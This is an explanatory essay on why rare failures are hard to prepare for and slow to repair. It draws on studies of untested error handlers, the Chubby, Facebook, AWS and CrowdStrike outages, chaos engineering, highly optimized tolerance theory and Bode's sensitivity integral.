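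Weaker evidence suggests that routine manual work preserves diagnostic skill. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, seven people with the AI assistant asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They averaged 65% on the quiz, about as well as the people without AI. Four who had the assistant do all the coding averaged 39%, though they finished in 19.5 minutes instead of 22. These groups were very small, and the participants chose how to work, so the seven may already have been better programmers.

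Practice on real equipment can be dangerous. In 1967 a Delta Air Lines crew crashed a DC-8 in New Orleans while practising a landing with two of its four engines idling, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground. Simulators removed most of that risk, but they cost money and working time. Suppose each of an airline's 1,000 crews spends one $5,000 session a year on an emergency that the airline will face once in 30 years. The airline then pays $150 million for each time a crew uses the training. That could be a fair price for saving a full airliner, but dozens of other emergencies are just as rare, and the airline can't rehearse them all.

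Trainers also cannot rehearse a failure that they have ruled out or never imagined. Bainbridge wrote that "unknown faults cannot be simulated." At Fukushima, the operators read their emergency manuals by torchlight and found no instructions that fitted their situation. The manuals for severe accidents covered only causes inside the plant, had no section on losing all electrical power, and were written on the assumption that the gauges and switches in the control room would work. More drills based on those manuals would have trained the operators for a different emergency.

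Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of a fixed response to each known fault. She thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions ran out. Trainers can also rehearse the loss of a function without specifying the cause. For example, they can turn off the control room's lights and gauges and ask the operators to find out whether the reactor is being cooled. This exercise is useful even if nobody believes a 14-metre wave could hit the plant.

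After the 2011 Fukushima accident, INPO (2012), a safety organisation run by the American nuclear industry, concluded that neither the plant's owner nor the wider industry had been ready to keep reactors safe under such extreme conditions. American plants then bought portable pumps and generators that staff can connect if the permanent ones are disabled, whatever the cause. In *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the National Academies judged this programme and the accompanying changes to procedures and operator training useful, but they have not yet been tested in a comparable accident. Some software companies can test their preparations more directly by deliberately shutting down parts of their own services.

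## Why do recovery software and dependent services fail too?

Programmers write error handlers, pieces of code that run only when something goes wrong, such as a disk filling up or another machine not responding. This code may never have worked, even though it doesn't fade with disuse as a technician's skills can. An error handler is standby equipment, like the hospital's generator, and a fault in it stays hidden until the handler runs.

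Suppose a program saves a record 1,000 times a second, and about once a month a save fails and the error handler runs. A bug that breaks one run in 1,000 will show up after about a second if it is in the saving code, but after about 83 years if it is in the handler. A bug that breaks every run of the handler will show up within a month or so, but only when a save has already failed.

People who build on a reliable service have a related problem. If the service almost never stops, they get no reminders to plan for an outage.

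### Error handlers that nobody had run

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 failures in five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five are meant to keep working when individual machines fail. The researchers randomly sampled serious failures reported since 2010 from the programs' bug trackers. They excluded failures reported by the person assigned to fix them, since these had probably turned up in testing. Two people investigated each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

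Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of these, the program had detected a survivable error and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures. Failures in the sample that involved a mishandled error were catastrophic more than half the time, while the rest were catastrophic about 3% of the time.

Many of the mistakes were simple.

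| What was wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The programmer had left a note to finish the handler later | 2% |
| The handler was wrong in a way that any test running it would have exposed | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex bug | 34% |
| Error handling was not to blame | 8% |

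Simple tests or a quick review of the handlers would have caught the cases in the first four rows, which add up to 58%. One unfinished handler brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines, and a user had to log in to each of them to clear the stuck programs. The complex bugs were harder to foresee. In one, a machine with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. HDFS accepted these reports without checking and marked good data as lost for everyone.

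Some programmers had left error handlers empty because they thought the errors were impossible. One handler in HBase contained only the comment "Will never happen", but a number that grew too large could cause the error, and ignoring it could lose data. This resembles Adams's joke. Yuan and colleagues also blame deadlines and the difficulty of reasoning about abnormal conditions. They wrote a program called Aspirator to find such handlers, and it found five empty ones in its own code.

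The 92% figure doesn't show that error handlers usually fail. When a program can survive the loss of any one machine, an error that it handles properly doesn't become a catastrophe, so we should expect most of the remaining catastrophes to involve bad handling. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample leaves out the many errors that programs handled correctly. The 58% figure is better evidence that people had neglected the handlers, although with only 48 cases, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 44% to 72%.

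Aspirator's results support the same conclusion. It found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the problems to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143. Most of these systems' developers already used other automatic bug finders.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because recovery code that runs several times a day can evidently still be wrong. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, studied 103 bugs in how four systems recover when a machine crashes. In a cluster of several hundred machines, one crashes every couple of hours, according to *Paper review. An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs* (2019).

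The findings of Yuan and colleagues suggest a reason. About 77% of the failures they studied needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the events had to happen in a particular order. Even if crashes happen every day, a crash between two particular steps of a particular operation may happen only once in years. *DDBench* (2026), a set of 60 bugs for testing AI debugging tools, puts 19 of them in a family called "protocol and recovery failures". The bugs were chosen for the benchmark, so this proportion doesn't show how often such bugs occur.

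### Chubby, a service that people trusted too much

Google runs an internal service called Chubby that lets machines sharing a job agree on which one is in charge, so that two of them don't change the same data at once. Google spread the copies of Chubby's global version across different regions, and the whole service almost never went down. Teams began to build services that couldn't work without it, assuming it would always be available. Whenever global Chubby did fail, their services failed too, often in ways that Google's users could see.

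Chubby had become a critical dependency, a service whose failure makes another service fail. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, explain how Google budgets for these. If a service has N critical dependencies whose outages rarely overlap, the share of time it loses is about

u = u₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N,

where u₀ comes from the service's own faults and each other term comes from one dependency.

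Their example is a service with a target of 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Five critical dependencies with 99.999% availability use up about 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. The engineers expect one full outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service, which together count as 1.6 full outages. That gives them about 17 minutes for each full outage. Detection takes two minutes and getting an engineer to start work takes five, so ten are left for the repair.

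If each of the five dependencies had only 99.99% availability, they would cause about 263 minutes of downtime a year, five times the service's allowance. Google's rule of thumb is therefore that a critical dependency should be ten times as reliable as the service that uses it. The factor of ten comes from reserving half of the allowance for dependencies and dividing it among the five to ten that a typical service has. Each dependency counts only once, even if several others rely on it.

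To apply the rule, a team has to know how reliable its dependencies are, and a good record can be misleading. Suppose a lock service has a guaranteed availability of 99.95%, which allows about 66 minutes of downtime a quarter, but it hasn't had an outage in three years. A team aiming for 99.99% can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so that guarantee is too weak for it. If the team relies on the service's record instead, a single 66-minute outage will use up more than a year of the team's allowed downtime.

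Google's engineers decided that global Chubby should meet its availability target without greatly exceeding it. If no real failure has taken it below the target in a quarter, they briefly shut it down on purpose. A team that has added an unsafe dependency then finds out within months.

Suppose teams add two unsafe dependencies on the lock service every quarter, and it has a real outage once in five years. Without planned outages, about 40 services will fail together in that outage. With a planned outage each quarter, about two services fail each time and their teams fix them. About 40 services still fail in total, but engineers are watching each time and can end the outage.

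The evidence for causing failures deliberately is mainly Google's own account, which doesn't include measurements showing fewer outages. A deliberate failure can also spread further than planned. Google's *Emergency Response* describes how engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to look for hidden dependencies. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers tried to reverse the change but couldn't, because they had never tested the procedure for doing so. They restored access within an hour by a method they had tried before.

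### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went down for about six hours. Richard (2022), who works on reliability at Facebook's parent company, Meta, recalled the outage in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Facebook (2021) published an explanation the day after the outage.

During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to check the available capacity of the backbone, the private network that links Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook has not identified the command or the bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman referred the magazine back to the company's explanation.

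A second safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites give the company's network addresses to the rest of the internet on request. If one of these sites can't reach the data centres, its own connection is presumed faulty and it stops advertising itself. That is sensible when one site loses contact, but this time they all did, so they all withdrew. Nobody outside could find Facebook's servers, even though the servers that held the addresses were still running.

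The engineers' repair tools depended on the same network. Engineers couldn't reach the data centres by the normal route or the separate emergency route, and the loss of the address system broke many of the programs they used to investigate outages. So they had to travel to the data centres, which Facebook had made hard to enter. Designers had also deliberately made the hardware and routers difficult to modify, even for people inside.

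Facebook argued that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. The rule for access hatches supports that argument in principle, because a door that lets an engineer in quickly may also let in an intruder. This risk belongs in the term for failures that access itself causes. But the argument is a weaker defence of the emergency network route, which was useless in the one situation it existed for. Facebook could have made the route independent of the backbone without weakening security.

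Google came close to the same trouble when it sent a faulty configuration to all its services at once. They began crashing repeatedly, and many internal tools stopped working too. Some engineers went to secure rooms with a backup connection, and command-line tools that didn't need the broken services still worked, although Google admits that its engineers should have practised with them more. The engineer who had sent the change happened to see colleagues complaining and reversed it within five minutes. Google credits luck for part of the quick recovery. It was less well prepared in February 2017, when a fault logged millions of users out of their accounts. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) reports that the teams handling the fault had expected to coordinate through Google's own chat and video services, which needed those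 logins.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, its large group of data centres in Northern Virginia began to fail. People could no longer reach services including ChatGPT, Snapchat, Venmo and Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025).

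The trouble started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the database lost its network address. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently install the latest list, so that the others can continue if one fails. One Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it installed the list, a second Enactor installed a much newer one. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer list with its old one. When the second Enactor cleaned up old lists, it deleted the one the slow Enactor had just installed. This left DynamoDB's address record empty, and no Enactor could install another list.

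The fault could occur only when two Enactors were working at once, so the spare copies helped cause it. Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the address by 2:25 a.m.

Another AWS service, EC2, which rents out virtual machines, then failed to recover. Its manager programs keep a lease on each physical server and renew it every few minutes. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

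Suppose, for example, that a manager can renew 100 leases a second and an attempt expires after 60 seconds. If 60,000 attempts arrive together, the first 6,000 succeed. Every later attempt has expired by the time the manager reaches it, so it rejoins the queue and again waits far longer than 60 seconds. After the first minute, the manager works at full speed without renewing any more leases.

AWS wrote that it had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to make matters worse. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting selected managers. This emptied the queues, and all the leases were back by 5:28.

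By then another system had a backlog of network settings to send out, so new virtual machines started without working connections. Their automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers turned off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began. DynamoDB itself was down for only about a fifth of that time.

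The night also exposed hidden dependencies like those on Chubby. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, couldn't run queries anywhere in the world, because a defect made Redshift rely on a login system in Virginia. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-information system if that system didn't respond. The system returned invalid data instead, so the bypass didn't activate and the site locked customers out.

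The recovery procedure may have been missing because the failure was so rare. AWS's list of public reports on its largest outages, which goes back to 2011, includes only one earlier DynamoDB disruption, in September 2015, so AWS's engineers had had few chances to watch the managers recover from a long loss of the database. But AWS doesn't explain why nobody had written a procedure, and it could have been an ordinary oversight. Google's account of Chubby is stronger evidence for complacency, because Google's engineers reported what the other teams had assumed.

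Customers who had prepared did better. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia were delayed. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, so a company with enough of them didn't need to start more.

### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers can test recovery code before they need it by deliberately causing a failure, which is called fault injection, or chaos engineering when done to a live service. Using an untested remedy during an outage can make the outage worse. Walcer and colleagues report that during a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky method of shedding load that caused further failures.

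Facebook's outage offers some evidence that drills help. The company had long run exercises called "storms", in which engineers take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts during the outage, so restarting everything at once after engineers had restored the backbone could have overloaded the power supply as well as the software. Facebook credits the storms for a careful restart without further large failures. But no storm had simulated the loss of the backbone, so the drills had not prepared the engineers to reach the data centres.

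After its own outage, AWS said it would add tests that exercise the lease managers' recovery. It could cut the managers off from DynamoDB in a test system and observe what happens when the database returns, without shutting down DynamoDB for customers every quarter.

Random fault injection can miss bugs. Hadoop's developers already had a tool for injecting errors, and Yuan and colleagues think it had probably missed the failures in their sample. Just eight kinds of event can form 512 different sequences of three, and each event may also have to hit a particular machine or piece of data. In *CrashTuner*, which presents a bug-finding tool, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2019) called random injection ineffective against crash-recovery bugs.

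More directed tests are more likely to find bugs in recovery code, and they can be small. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, and small automated tests could reproduce 77%. They recommend starting from each error handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it. Another approach is to crash and restart machines in many combinations, favouring those that make new parts of the code run. Gao's tool for doing this, presented in *Coverage Guided Fault Injection for Cloud Systems*, found four unknown bugs and one known bug in ZooKeeper, HDFS and HBase, more than other methods did. This is useful, but five bugs is a small number for three such heavily used systems.

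Large language models may widen the range of faults that testers can introduce. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults that such models wrote for OpenStack, a cloud-computing system, with faults generated by fixed rules. The models could fit a fault to the surrounding code without anyone first writing a rule for it. Testers still had to limit what the models changed, confirm that each fault took effect and judge whether the whole system behaved correctly.

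### Making recovery the normal way to start

George Candea and Armando Fox proposed a more radical remedy in *Crash-Only Software* (2003). Most programs can either shut down in an orderly way or crash, and they start differently after a crash. Candea and Fox proposed eliminating orderly shutdown. An operator stops a crash-only program by killing it, and it always starts by running its recovery code. If the operator restarts it every week to install updates, the recovery code runs at least 52 times a year, so a bug in it will probably appear during a planned update.

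The program has to keep anything important in a separate store that survives the crash, much as programs that train AI models restart from a saved state. When it crashes, other programs have to wait and then repeat their requests. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) found that programmers often get retries wrong. About two-thirds of the retry bugs it studied came from bad policies, such as retrying errors that will never go away, and the rest came from broken mechanisms. The AWS managers' endless renewals show how much harm too many simultaneous retries can do.

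Among these outages, AWS's recovery comes closest to being evidence for crash-only design. Nobody had a procedure for recovering the overloaded managers, but restarting them worked because it discarded the queue they couldn't clear, and the leases could be rebuilt. The failures that Yuan and colleagues studied give mixed support. About 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, and frequent restarts might prevent some of those. But starting a service was one of the necessary events in 58% of the failures, so restarting is also risky. Practicing restarts should expose some of these bugs, but the crash-recovery bugs that Gao and colleagues collected show that it won't expose them all.

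A restart also can't repair damage outside the program. Restarting a DynamoDB customer's software would not have filled in the empty address record. When Google sent out its faulty configuration, services restarted, read the same configuration and crashed again.

Even if restarting one machine becomes routine, restarting thousands at once is still rare. A bug in Google's automation once triggered a disk erase on every machine in a group of small server sites around the world. Engineers moved the traffic to larger sites within an hour, so users may have noticed only some delay. But the system that reinstalled software on the erased machines couldn't handle thousands at once, and restoring most of the capacity took three days.

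## Does protection against expected faults create fragility to others?

Google could have built a system large enough to reinstall software on thousands of machines at once, but it would have cost money every day and sat idle most of the time. Designers with a limited budget tend to spend it on the faults they expect, which can leave a system badly prepared for other faults.

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle proposed a theory called highly optimized tolerance, or HOT. It holds that tuning a system to withstand expected disturbances, through design or evolution, makes it very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

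### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle explain the theory in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a simple model of forest fires. The forest is a 32 by 32 grid, and each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to trees in the four neighbouring cells, then to their neighbours, and stops only at empty cells. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards.

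A forester who plants trees at random on a large grid can't get a very high yield. When the forest is sparse, the trees stand in small, separate clusters, so a fire burns little, but there is little timber. Once trees fill about 59% of the grid, clusters join up across the forest and a single spark can burn a large part of it. The yield is highest near that density and falls towards zero as the forester plants more.

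A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. In Carlson and Doyle's example, most land near the upper left corner. A computer started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This produced dense patches of trees separated by lines of empty cells, which act as firebreaks. The firebreaks were far apart where sparks were rare but close together near the corner, so a fire there burned only a few trees. The yield was above 90%.

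This forest has two weaknesses that a random forest lacks. If a tree grows in a firebreak, fire can cross it and burn the next patch. The forest also does badly if sparks start to land evenly across the grid, because most of them then hit the large patches, which cover the most ground. Carlson and Doyle found that the chance of a fire of a given size is then proportional to that size. In a random forest, it makes no difference where sparks tend to land, and a few misplaced trees hardly matter.

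The tuned forest is fragile only compared with its planned performance. A large random forest with trees in 90% of its cells would have a yield of about 9%, because nine sparks in ten would start a fire that burned nearly everything. In the tuned forest, a spark in an unexpected place burns only one large patch.

Foresters can also plant fewer trees than would give the best yield and use the space for extra firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle say engineers commonly give up some peak performance in this way. They warn that their model does not represent any specific system and has little to do with real forest management, but they think many real systems share its main features. One of their examples is computer networks, which can survive the loss of a router but are very sensitive to software bugs. The Amazon outage of October 2025 fits this description, since it began with a bug in how spare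 copies of one program interacted.

### Dividing a fixed amount of protection

The forester's problem is to divide a limited amount of protection among events that are not equally likely. Let pᵢ be the probability that the next event is of kind i, and rᵢ the protection against that kind. Suppose that an event of kind i causes a loss of

rᵢ^(−β),

where β is a positive number that measures how well protection works. If β is 1, doubling the protection halves the loss. The designer has a fixed total of protection, R, and wants to minimise the expected loss,

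Σ pᵢ·rᵢ^(−β), with Σ rᵢ = R.

At the best division, the designer can't gain by moving a little protection from one kind of event to another. An extra unit must therefore save the same expected loss wherever it goes. The saving from an extra unit is the rate at which expected loss falls as rᵢ rises, so for every kind of event

β·pᵢ·rᵢ^(−β−1) = μ,

where μ is the same constant throughout. Solving for rᵢ gives

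rᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)),

and putting this into the formula for the loss gives

loss per event ∝ pᵢ^(−β/(1+β)).

Rarer events therefore get less protection and do more damage when they happen. Each event's contribution to the expected loss is pᵢ times its loss, which is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)), so rarer events still contribute less.

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle derive the result for a version of the forest model in which β is the number of dimensions. In an ordinary two-dimensional forest, β is 2 because doubling the number of firebreaks in each direction cuts each patch to a quarter of its area. *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) gives the same rule for protection spread continuously over an area.

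With β = 1, an event 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the protection and causes ten times the loss when it happens, but contributes only a tenth as much to expected loss. Suppose a factory's motors fail 100 times as often as its gearboxes, and its mechanics have 11 days a year to train for repairs. Each failure costs $1 million divided by the number of days they train for that type of failure. Spending ten days on motors and one on gearboxes minimizes the expected cost.

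| Training days (motors / gearboxes) | Cost of a motor failure | Cost of a gearbox failure | Average cost per failure | Average if both were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 1 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $109,000 | $550,000 |
| 9 / 2 | $111,000 | $500,000 | $115,000 | $306,000 |
| 5.5 / 5.5 | $182,000 | $182,000 | $182,000 | $182,000 |

The $1 million bill for a gearbox results from good design, because any other division would have raised the average cost. Adams's joke holds here for much the same reason as it does under the access rule for a single part.

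The last column shows the costs if the planners were wrong and gearboxes failed as often as motors. The ten-to-one division would then cost three times as much as an even one. But the planners have a wide margin for error, because the even division becomes cheaper only if gearboxes account for more than one failure in 11, about nine times the expected share.

Reading "loss" as repair cost is an interpretation. Carlson and Doyle's theory is about the damage an event does, and they did not derive it from repair records. The interpretation is reasonable when people can lower the cost of a particular repair by preparing for it, with training, spare parts or a hatch. It works less well when one preparation helps with many failures. A mechanic who trains on motors also learns something about gearboxes, and the formula leaves this out. The formula also treats the probabilities as fixed, although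 designers can often spend money to make a failure less likely.

### Paying to avoid the worst losses

A planner who minimises average cost treats one loss of $1 million as no worse than ten losses of $100,000, but the single large loss could bankrupt a small company. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, pointed out that disastrous fires happen too often in a forest tuned for average yield, even if every firebreak is perfect and the sparks fall exactly as expected.

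They changed the designer's aim. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, they score the outcome as

(1 − s)^α / α.

When α is 1, the designer cares only about the average, so losing half the forest is five times as bad as losing a tenth of it. Lower values give more weight to large losses. At α = −5, losing half the forest is about 45 times as bad as losing a tenth. For any negative α, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

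In a simulated forest of 128 by 128 cells, the design that maximized average yield had a mean yield of 0.904. The mean yield was 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. Risk-averse design therefore reduced the yield by less than 2% and eliminated fires that burned everything. Newman and his co-authors named this approach "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

The training example shows why the increase in average cost can be small. Small changes to the best division of training days barely affect the average. Moving one day from motors to gearboxes halves the cost of a gearbox failure and raises the average cost by less than 6%.

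Newman and colleagues also conjectured, but did not test, that a gap in a firebreak or a change in where sparks land would harm their design less, because its largest patches are smaller. They warned that risk aversion could reduce average performance more in other models, including the one that divides a fixed amount of protection among kinds of event. *Optimal design with uncertainties* (2026) compared the two aims in the computer optimisation of shapes under random conditions. There too, giving extreme cases more weight produced more conservative designs with worse average performance.

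These results weaken the claim that tuned systems must be prone to disaster. Severe losses from rare, foreseen events result from designing to minimise the average loss, and a designer can choose a different aim. But even a risk-averse designer has to know which events are possible, and can't set aside training days for a failure that nobody has imagined.

### How well does the theory fit real systems?

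Carlson and Doyle also used HOT to explain a pattern called a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes events of at least that size rarer by about the same factor. The sizes of fires, power cuts and web files roughly follow this pattern, each with its own factor.

The theory's fit to the data is disputed. Newman and colleagues solved a continuous version of the forest model and found a factor of about 32 in two dimensions, while the factor for real forest fires is about three. Manning and colleagues replied that 32 applies where firebreaks are plentiful. Where firebreaks are scarce, another version of the theory gives about three, matching the wildfire data. Manning and colleagues say this version also agrees well with data on web files and power cuts. But a match with one version is only modest support if several versions predict different factors. *Re-inventing Willis*, a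 survey of explanations of power laws, objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to obtain theirs.

Another difficulty is that HOT assumes a single designer, or an evolutionary process that works like one. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the designer with many self-interested players. If 100 people each own a plot of the forest, each pays for firebreaks on their own land but not for damage when fire spreads to a neighbour, so they may build too few. This assumption is often more realistic, since the internet and many electricity networks have many owners.

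These disputes matter less for fragility than for power laws, which Carlson and Doyle call the least important of HOT's four features. They suggest a more direct test that doesn't depend on power laws, which is to change a small detail of a system and see whether its behaviour changes radically. Water can flow smoothly through a straight, polished pipe at about 100 times the speed at which it becomes turbulent in a rough, twisting pipe of the same width. But slight vibration or a little roughness in the wall can disrupt the smooth flow in the polished pipe.

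### Bode's integral

Control theory has a provable trade-off involving feedback. A feedback controller measures a system's output and corrects it, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

Corrections that reduce slow disturbances can make faster ones worse if they take effect after a delay. Someone adjusting a shower whose water takes ten seconds to travel from the tap can correct a temperature that drifts over several minutes. But if the temperature swings from hot to cold and back every 20 seconds, each correction arrives just as the swing has reversed, so they add hot water when the shower is already too hot.

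Engineers measure this with the sensitivity, |S(ω)|, the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance with frequency ω. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback cuts the effect to a tenth, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it doubles the effect. In 1945 Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published the result that, under certain conditions,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, and the two areas cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

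If a controller cuts all disturbances below one cycle per second to a tenth of their size, it has to amplify others. Spreading the amplification evenly between one and three cycles per second more than triples the disturbances in that range, while spreading it evenly between one and 11 increases them by only 26%. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, compares the control engineer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but can't get rid of it. Spreading the amplification thinly over an infinite range would do no harm, but Stein points out that engineers can shape a system's response precisely only up to some limited frequency, because the hardware's behaviour is too uncertain beyond it.

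The result holds only for a system that responds in proportion to its input and does not change over time. The system and its controller must also be stable before they are connected in a loop. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the remaining condition as at least two more poles than zeros, which means that at high frequencies the combined response of the system and controller falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency.

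If the system is unstable, the integral is positive, so feedback has to amplify disturbances more than it reduces them. The X-29, an experimental aircraft, was so unstable that without computer control a small disturbance in pitch could double in about 0.12 seconds. In Stein's simplified calculation, the controller had to amplify some disturbances about 1.7 times. Keeping the peak amplification below about 1.3 would have guaranteed one of the military's required safety margins, and a stable aircraft with the same equipment would have had a peak of about 1.1. Stein recalled that the design teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, when a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown that the requirement was barely achievable.

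Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked this calculation for NASA. He confirmed the general lesson but found errors in Stein's estimate of the highest usable frequency. For example, Stein thought the airframe's vibrations began at about 40 radians per second, but NASA's documents list the first at about 70. The integral fixes the total, but the amplification a designer has to accept also depends on the hardware.

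### Why this is not a general law

Bode's integral works like a conservation law. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* finds the same trade-off between robustness and fragility in a model of how feedback regulates the number of cells, and calls it "conservation of robustness". That description fits the model but doesn't apply to robustness in general, although some people read the integral as proof that a system can become more robust in one way only by becoming equally fragile in another.

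Even within control theory, the two areas don't always cancel. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example with only one more pole than zeros, in which the integral is −π/2, so feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them. Muramatsu (2025), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, analysed a controller for disturbances that nearly repeat, such as the vibration of a rotating machine. The controller uses time delays to compare each cycle with earlier ones. With suitable settings, it can suppress such disturbances without amplifying any others, and the integral is again negative, but poorly chosen settings still cause amplification at some frequencies. Both examples depend on the response falling slowly at high frequencies. Real hardware usually responds less and less as the frequency rises, so some amplification may return at frequencies that the equations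 leave out.

A more important limitation is that the integral counts every frequency equally, including those at which no disturbance occurs, so it doesn't measure harm. If a building sways in the wind only at low frequencies, a controller that amplifies high ones does little damage. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* describes a similar trade-off in living tissue, where feedback makes the number of nerve cells less sensitive to how fast cells grow and die, but more sensitive to the strength of the feedback signal. The tissue is better off if that signal varies less than the growth and death rates.

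The integral also does not cover broken parts, missing procedures or the cost of repairs. A programmer who completes one of the empty error handlers that Yuan and colleagues found makes the program more robust to one error without making it more fragile to another. This is possible because the program was worse than it needed to be. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when designers have already made every improvement that makes nothing else worse, or have spent a fixed budget as well as they can.

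*Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* makes the more cautious claim that feedback can't protect a system against every possible disturbance. Even if that is true, some designs could still be much less fragile than others.

### Reliability and resilience

Engineers increasingly separate how rarely a system fails from how well it recovers. *Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) rates things by how hard they are to break and how easily someone can restore them. A diamond is hard to break but impossible to restore, while a resettable electric fuse breaks easily but is soon working again. An egg does badly on both counts, and fungi do well on both. The theory of HOT also allows for things that rarely fail and recover easily, but it predicts that they will need a larger budget.

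Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, argue that engineers should base decisions about water, power and other essential services on resilience, the ability to anticipate and respond to disturbances. They think reliability is part of resilience but can also conflict with it. A system designed for the greatest reliability may be very efficient in normal operation but unable to reroute or repair itself after an event its designers did not model. But equipment that lets a system reconfigure itself adds complexity and more parts that can interact, which may make failures more frequent.

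This is a plausible account of what designers have to weigh, but it doesn't establish how often the conflict occurs. Paglioni and colleagues note that engineers have many ways to calculate reliability but no agreed way to measure a return to normal performance. A team with a reliability target but no recovery target will probably put most of its effort into reliability.

Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, argues that hidden fragility is inevitable in truly complex systems, though he presents this as a premise and says that researchers still have to test it and work out the mechanism. One of his examples is portfolio insurance, which means selling automatically as share prices fall. This can limit one investor's losses, but when many investors do it at once, their sales push prices down further and trigger more sales. Crutchfield says portfolio insurance is implicated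 in the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, although he also calls the crash still somewhat mysterious. The investors' protection failed all at once, as spare generators do when they share a flooded basement, but it also helped cause the fall in prices.

Security software can be dangerous for a similar reason. To stop attacks, software from the security company CrowdStrike had deep access to each computer and received frequent updates. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Paglioni and colleagues cite as an example of how faults spread between connected systems. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages, so a faulty one should reach fewer computers before someone stops it,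 but some customers will wait longer for protection against new attacks.

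## Are rarer failures really slower to repair?

CrowdStrike's faulty update was a rare failure that took technicians days to clear up. Such cases fit the claim that rare failures are slow to repair, but they would also turn up if the claim were false, because engineers tend to eliminate the easy failures first and people tend to remember the disasters.

### When the easy failures disappear

Suppose a system fails ten times a year. Nine of the failures take an hour to repair and one takes 20 hours, so the average repair takes 2.9 hours. If engineers then eliminate the nine one-hour failures, the average rises to 20 hours, although no repair has become harder and yearly downtime has fallen from 29 hours to 20.

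The redesign lowered the failure rate and raised the average repair time, so it fits the literal wording of the claim. A manager planning next year's staffing should expect a long repair. But the redesign didn't make anything harder to fix, because the 20-hour repair took just as long before it.

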